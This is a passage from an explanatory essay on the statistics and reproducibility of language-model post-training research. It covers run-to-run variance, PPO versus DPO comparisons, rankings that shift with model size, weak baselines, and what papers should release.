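or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independently measured rates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.5 points. By the usual 5% standard, the rates have to differ by almost two standard errors, or about 5 points. With human labels and human evaluation, AlpacaFarm's PPO policy beat best-of-1024 sampling by 55.1% to 50.7%, which falls just short.

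That calculation is too strict if both policies answered the same prompts. Some prompts are harder to win than others for both policies, and much of this variation cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. If the two policies get different verdicts on a share $q$ of the prompts, the standard error of a small difference is roughly $\sqrt{q/n}$. With $q=0.25$, the standard error is 1.8 points, and a gap of 3.5 points is enough. Readers need the verdicts on individual prompts to work out $q$, and few papers print them.

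Pairing does nothing about variation between training runs. It can show that one saved policy is better than another, while the paper usually claims that one method is better than another. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same method, and suppose the researcher trains each method once. Then

$$\text{SE}^2\approx\frac{q}{n}+2\sigma^2.$$

If the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, is 2 points, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.3 points, and the required gap between methods rises from 3.5 to 6.5 points. Using more prompts reduces only the error from sampling prompts. With one run per method, the researcher can't estimate $\sigma$.

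In the book *What Broke & Why*, Verma uses a standard formula to plan the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$, each method needs about

$$k\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. The table applies it to three values of $\sigma$.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
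| 5 points, as in Verma's experiments | 16 runs | 44 runs | 98 runs |
| 2 points | 3 runs | 7 runs | 16 runs |
| 1 point | 1 run | 2 runs | 4 runs |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known, while a researcher has to estimate it from those same few runs. But the required number depends so heavily on $\sigma$ that no fixed rule, such as "always use three seeds", can be right for every experiment.

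### PPO against DPO

Running more seeds won't fix a comparison in which one method is badly set up. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and compared it with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, while PPO's did so about 57% of the time. DPO was also much easier to run, and it soon led many academic benchmarks.

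Xu, Fu and colleagues questioned this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They pointed out that the companies behind leading chatbots relied on PPO while academic results favoured DPO, and suspected that the academic versions of PPO were poorly tuned. With their own version, PPO beat DPO and the other methods on every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. They found three settings decisive:

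- **Advantage normalisation.** The code rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the reward model's scores.
- **A large batch.** Averaging over more answers makes each update less noisy.
- **A moving reference model.** The reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty restrains sudden changes more than gradual ones.

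The third setting departs from the classic pipeline, in which the reference model stays frozen. "PPO" therefore meant different things in the two papers.

Xu and colleagues also suggested why DPO might do worse. Its loss compares only the two answers in each preference pair, so training can lower the loss while making a third answer, which no annotator saw, much more likely. PPO generates new answers during training, so the reward model can score such an answer and the penalty can discourage it. This helps only if the reward model scores unfamiliar answers well, and it often doesn't.

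The 2024 results show that the earlier ranking depended on the implementation. They don't prove that PPO is generally better, since Xu and colleagues had set out to find what made PPO work. A fair test would give both methods the same number of tuning attempts and report that number. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) found smaller differences. PPO outscored DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Malik and colleagues later trained PPO policies with a wide range of reward models, and these policies scored only about as well as a DPO version of the same model.

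A small group with limited time for tuning has good reason to choose DPO, but it can't conclude from a quick PPO run that PPO is the worse algorithm.

### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove implementation differences by putting 51 training methods into one framework, OxRL, where they share code for loading models, handling data and evaluation. The study, published in March, covers about 240 runs. Its main comparison tests eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the training problems, without human annotators.

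The table shows the accuracy of four of these methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for answer length. The GRPO row is for the version that calculates the loss for each token.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion (adapters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
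| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 3.6 points higher than SFT, about six times the standard deviation between runs, which was close to 0.6 for both methods. SimPO trailed SFT by almost 16 points at that size but led it by 9 points at 7 billion. Someone who had tested only small models would have rejected SimPO, which scored highest at the larger size.

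Adapters probably didn't cause the reversal. Only the 7-billion-parameter models needed them, but Li also trained three methods with adapters at 3 billion parameters, and the results were within 1.6 points of full training. Li couldn't make the same comparison at 7 billion parameters because full training was too expensive.

The scoring rule explains much of the reversal. GSM8K scores usually count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under a more flexible rule that accepts other formats, SimPO's accuracy at 7 billion parameters falls 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and SFT's rises 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so nearly all of the 9-point gap comes from formatting. The 3-billion-parameter starting model is even more sensitive to the rule. It scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

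#### Identical runs and missing power

Li originally ran several seeds at every size, and nearly all of them gave exactly the same accuracy. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% three times. The framework had not passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so each run trained on the same examples in the same order. After fixing this, Li retrained every method except GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds, and DPO averaged 49.1%. Each method had one or two proper runs at 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter figures are in effect from single runs, so the 2-point gap between SimPO and DPO at that size means little.

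A separate part of the study compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each method. No variant was significantly better than the original after correction for the 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss function hardly matter.

The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The original DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across these runs. If the variants vary about as much, a difference must be at least about 5.5 points for five runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the stricter significance threshold. One variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points above DPO. Most researchers would publish a gain that large for a new method, but this study can't establish whether it is real. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses for all five seeds, which is hard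 to reconcile with the varying accuracies listed for every variant.

The differences between methods nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on harder mathematics problems, where the methods also ranked in a different order. OxRL is good evidence that a ranking from one model size and one test may not hold for other sizes or tests. It includes no PPO results and no human preferences, so it doesn't settle the dispute between PPO and DPO.

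### Do cheap experiments transfer?

Most groups have enough compute for many runs only with small models. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) applied the whole PPO pipeline to five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text (children's stories, news and encyclopedia articles). The 15 combinations took about 16 GPU-hours in total.

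The researchers made preference pairs automatically by damaging good text. The rejected version broke off halfway, had its sentences in the wrong order or continued a different passage. After PPO training, three of the 15 policies scored significantly higher than their SFT models, and one scored significantly lower. These tests used 200 prompts and a single training run for each combination. The scores came from the same reward model used in PPO training, so they show that PPO sometimes raised that reward, but not that people would prefer the results.

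Haque and colleagues propose that PPO helps when the SFT model is already fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and put the boundary at about 20. Of the eight combinations below this boundary, five gained more than 0.2 points of reward, while none above it did. The other three, which include all the news models in that group, gained nothing. Haque and colleagues chose the boundary after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models, and they leave open whether it applies to models with a billion parameters.

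The faults they found are more likely to transfer than the boundary. Some versions of the standard software silently froze the adapter weights, so training ran and produced a loss, but the policy never changed. That bug doesn't depend on model size, and a small run exposes it in minutes. A second fault was partly specific to small models. Below 200 million parameters, rounding in BF16 could push PPO's probability ratios above a million in the first few steps.

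Some findings hold at larger model sizes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* found the same trade-off between two kinds of failure in generated code at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Small experiments can find bugs and rule out settings that crash, using little compute. To support a claim that one method beats another, a group should repeat the comparison at two or more model sizes and check whether the gap grows, shrinks or changes sign.

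### A practitioner's record of failures

Verma's book is unusual in giving numbers for experiments that went wrong. In several cases the training was less misleading than the first measurement.

| First result | Later result |
|---|---|
| A search agent's training score stayed at 0.50 | Its real accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% |
| An agent answered 66.7% of 36 trivia questions correctly | It answered 55.6% correctly in a test with 500 |
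| A 14-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points on competition mathematics | It lost 23.6 points when allowed to reason at length before answering |
| One evaluation put a model trained in 16-bit precision 6.7 points ahead of one trained in 4-bit | Over four evaluations, the 4-bit model was 2.5 points ahead, well within the noise |
| A tool for faster generation had 28% of its proposed tokens accepted | Under a later software version, 0.05% were accepted with the same weights |

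On a 36-question test with accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Verma had been using tests of this size to choose between saved versions of a model, so many of those choices were due to chance.

In the longest example, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. In the first attempt, the model's outputs lost nearly all their variety within 30 steps and shrank to about four tokens. Changing the clipping rule stopped this, but the rewards remained sparse and noisy. Later attempts ran into a bias related to answer length, overfitting to a small set of tasks, and a collapse caused by keeping the learning rate too high. The sixth attempt was stable but stopped improving after about 1.5 billion tokens, probably because the tasks were too hard for the model. A paper that described only the sixth configuration would have left out the reasons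 for each setting.

Verma argues that journals and conferences mainly reward positive results, so each new group repeats experiments that have already failed for others. Publishing failures also helps readers recognize false positives. If 20 groups test a useless change, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, one of them will probably find a "significant" effect. If only that group publishes, readers will think the change works.

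However, a negative result needs as much evidence as a positive one, because a bug in the code may have caused the failure. The book also has unresolved problems. Two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma could not explain the difference but openly labels the conflict, so readers know not to rely on either figure. Verma also withdraws the claim that 4-bit training matches 16-bit training in one chapter, then upholds it and withdraws the opposite claim in a later one.

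### Weak baselines

An apparent improvement can also come from measuring the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the score reported by its developers or found in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly.

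If reinforcement learning taught OxRL's 3-billion-parameter model only how to format its answers, accuracy under the strict rule could rise from 10.7% to about 63% without the model getting any better at mathematics. Better instructions in the prompt might achieve much of the same gain without training.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested nine models under identical conditions. Changing only the evaluation seed moved scores by 5 to 15 points on small tests. One of these tests, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. Some of the original papers had averaged scores over 64 answers per question, while others had used one answer.

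For several 1.5-billion-parameter models already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the gains from reinforcement learning were within the random variation in the starting model's scores. Reinforcement learning on less heavily trained models gave larger gains, and gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better on new tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small tests. Repeated runs give a more reliable score for one trained policy but, like pairing, don't measure variation between training runs.

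Other studies explain how sound experiments can reach opposite conclusions. One surprising claim was that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect depended on the prompts and the starting model. With a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards can strengthen correct answers that the model already tends to give, but with a broad set they make its outputs more random and its results worse. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces several conflicting findings to how well the model already suits the task.

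The algorithm can also produce such an effect. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the action that the starting policy preferred, while the simpler REINFORCE algorithm did not. A researcher who used only GRPO might have concluded that the reward favoured that action.

These critiques concern verifiable rewards, where people can agree on the correct answer. Weak baselines are harder to spot in RLHF. A win rate depends on the judge, the opponent and the prompts, so there is often no official figure to compare it with. The best protection is to evaluate the SFT model and every competing method in the same way, and to tune the competing methods as carefully as the new one.

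### What a paper would have to release

| Release | What others could then do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, instructions and screenshots of the interface | Retrain on the same labels, or collect comparable new ones | Privacy and competition |
| The starting, reward and final models from every run | Swap components and test the policies on new prompts | Competition |
| The final answers and the verdict on each one | Recalculate the errors and use a different judge | Few, if the prompts are public |
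| Code, settings and exact software versions | Rerun the experiment | Staff time |
| The number of runs and settings tried for each method, including failures | Judge whether the comparison was fair | Little reward for the authors |

Verma attaches a short file containing most of the technical details to every trained model. It records the versions of the model and software, the seeds, how the code averages the loss and where it applies the KL penalty. It also stores digital fingerprints of the tokeniser, the evaluation script and the template that formats conversations, so a later user can tell if any of them has changed. A version for RLHF would also need the label file, the annotators' instructions and the exact version of any language model used as a judge. Masters and colleagues proposed rollout cards, which would cover the outputs that such a file leaves out.

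Cost is a serious obstacle to repeated training but a weak reason not to share results. One of Verma's mathematics runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 28 hours on one H100. Given the variation in Verma's results, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes 32 runs, or about 900 GPU-hours, which costs $2,700 at the $3 an hour that Li assumes. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 5,500 GPU-hours and cost over $16,000. Groups that can't afford this can still publish a single run if they say it is a single run. Sharing results is much easier, since 805 answers and their verdicts take up only a few megabytes.

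Privacy is a harder obstacle to releasing data. Customers' conversations may identify them even after a company removes their names, and annotators on a small team may be recognisable from what they write. A company could have the same annotators label a separate set of public prompts and release only that set. Others could then check whether the method's advantage appears on the public set, but they still couldn't verify the result on the private data.

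Companies also have commercial reasons to keep labels and reward models secret, since competitors could use them to train their own systems. A company could let an outside group inspect the experiment under a confidentiality agreement, but readers would have to trust that group's report. Numbers of runs, margins of error and tuning attempts reveal much less to a competitor. If the company publishes these with a precise description of the method, other researchers can at least look for the effect in open models. If they don't find it, the company can reply that the method works only at a larger scale, and OxRL's results make that reply hard to dismiss.
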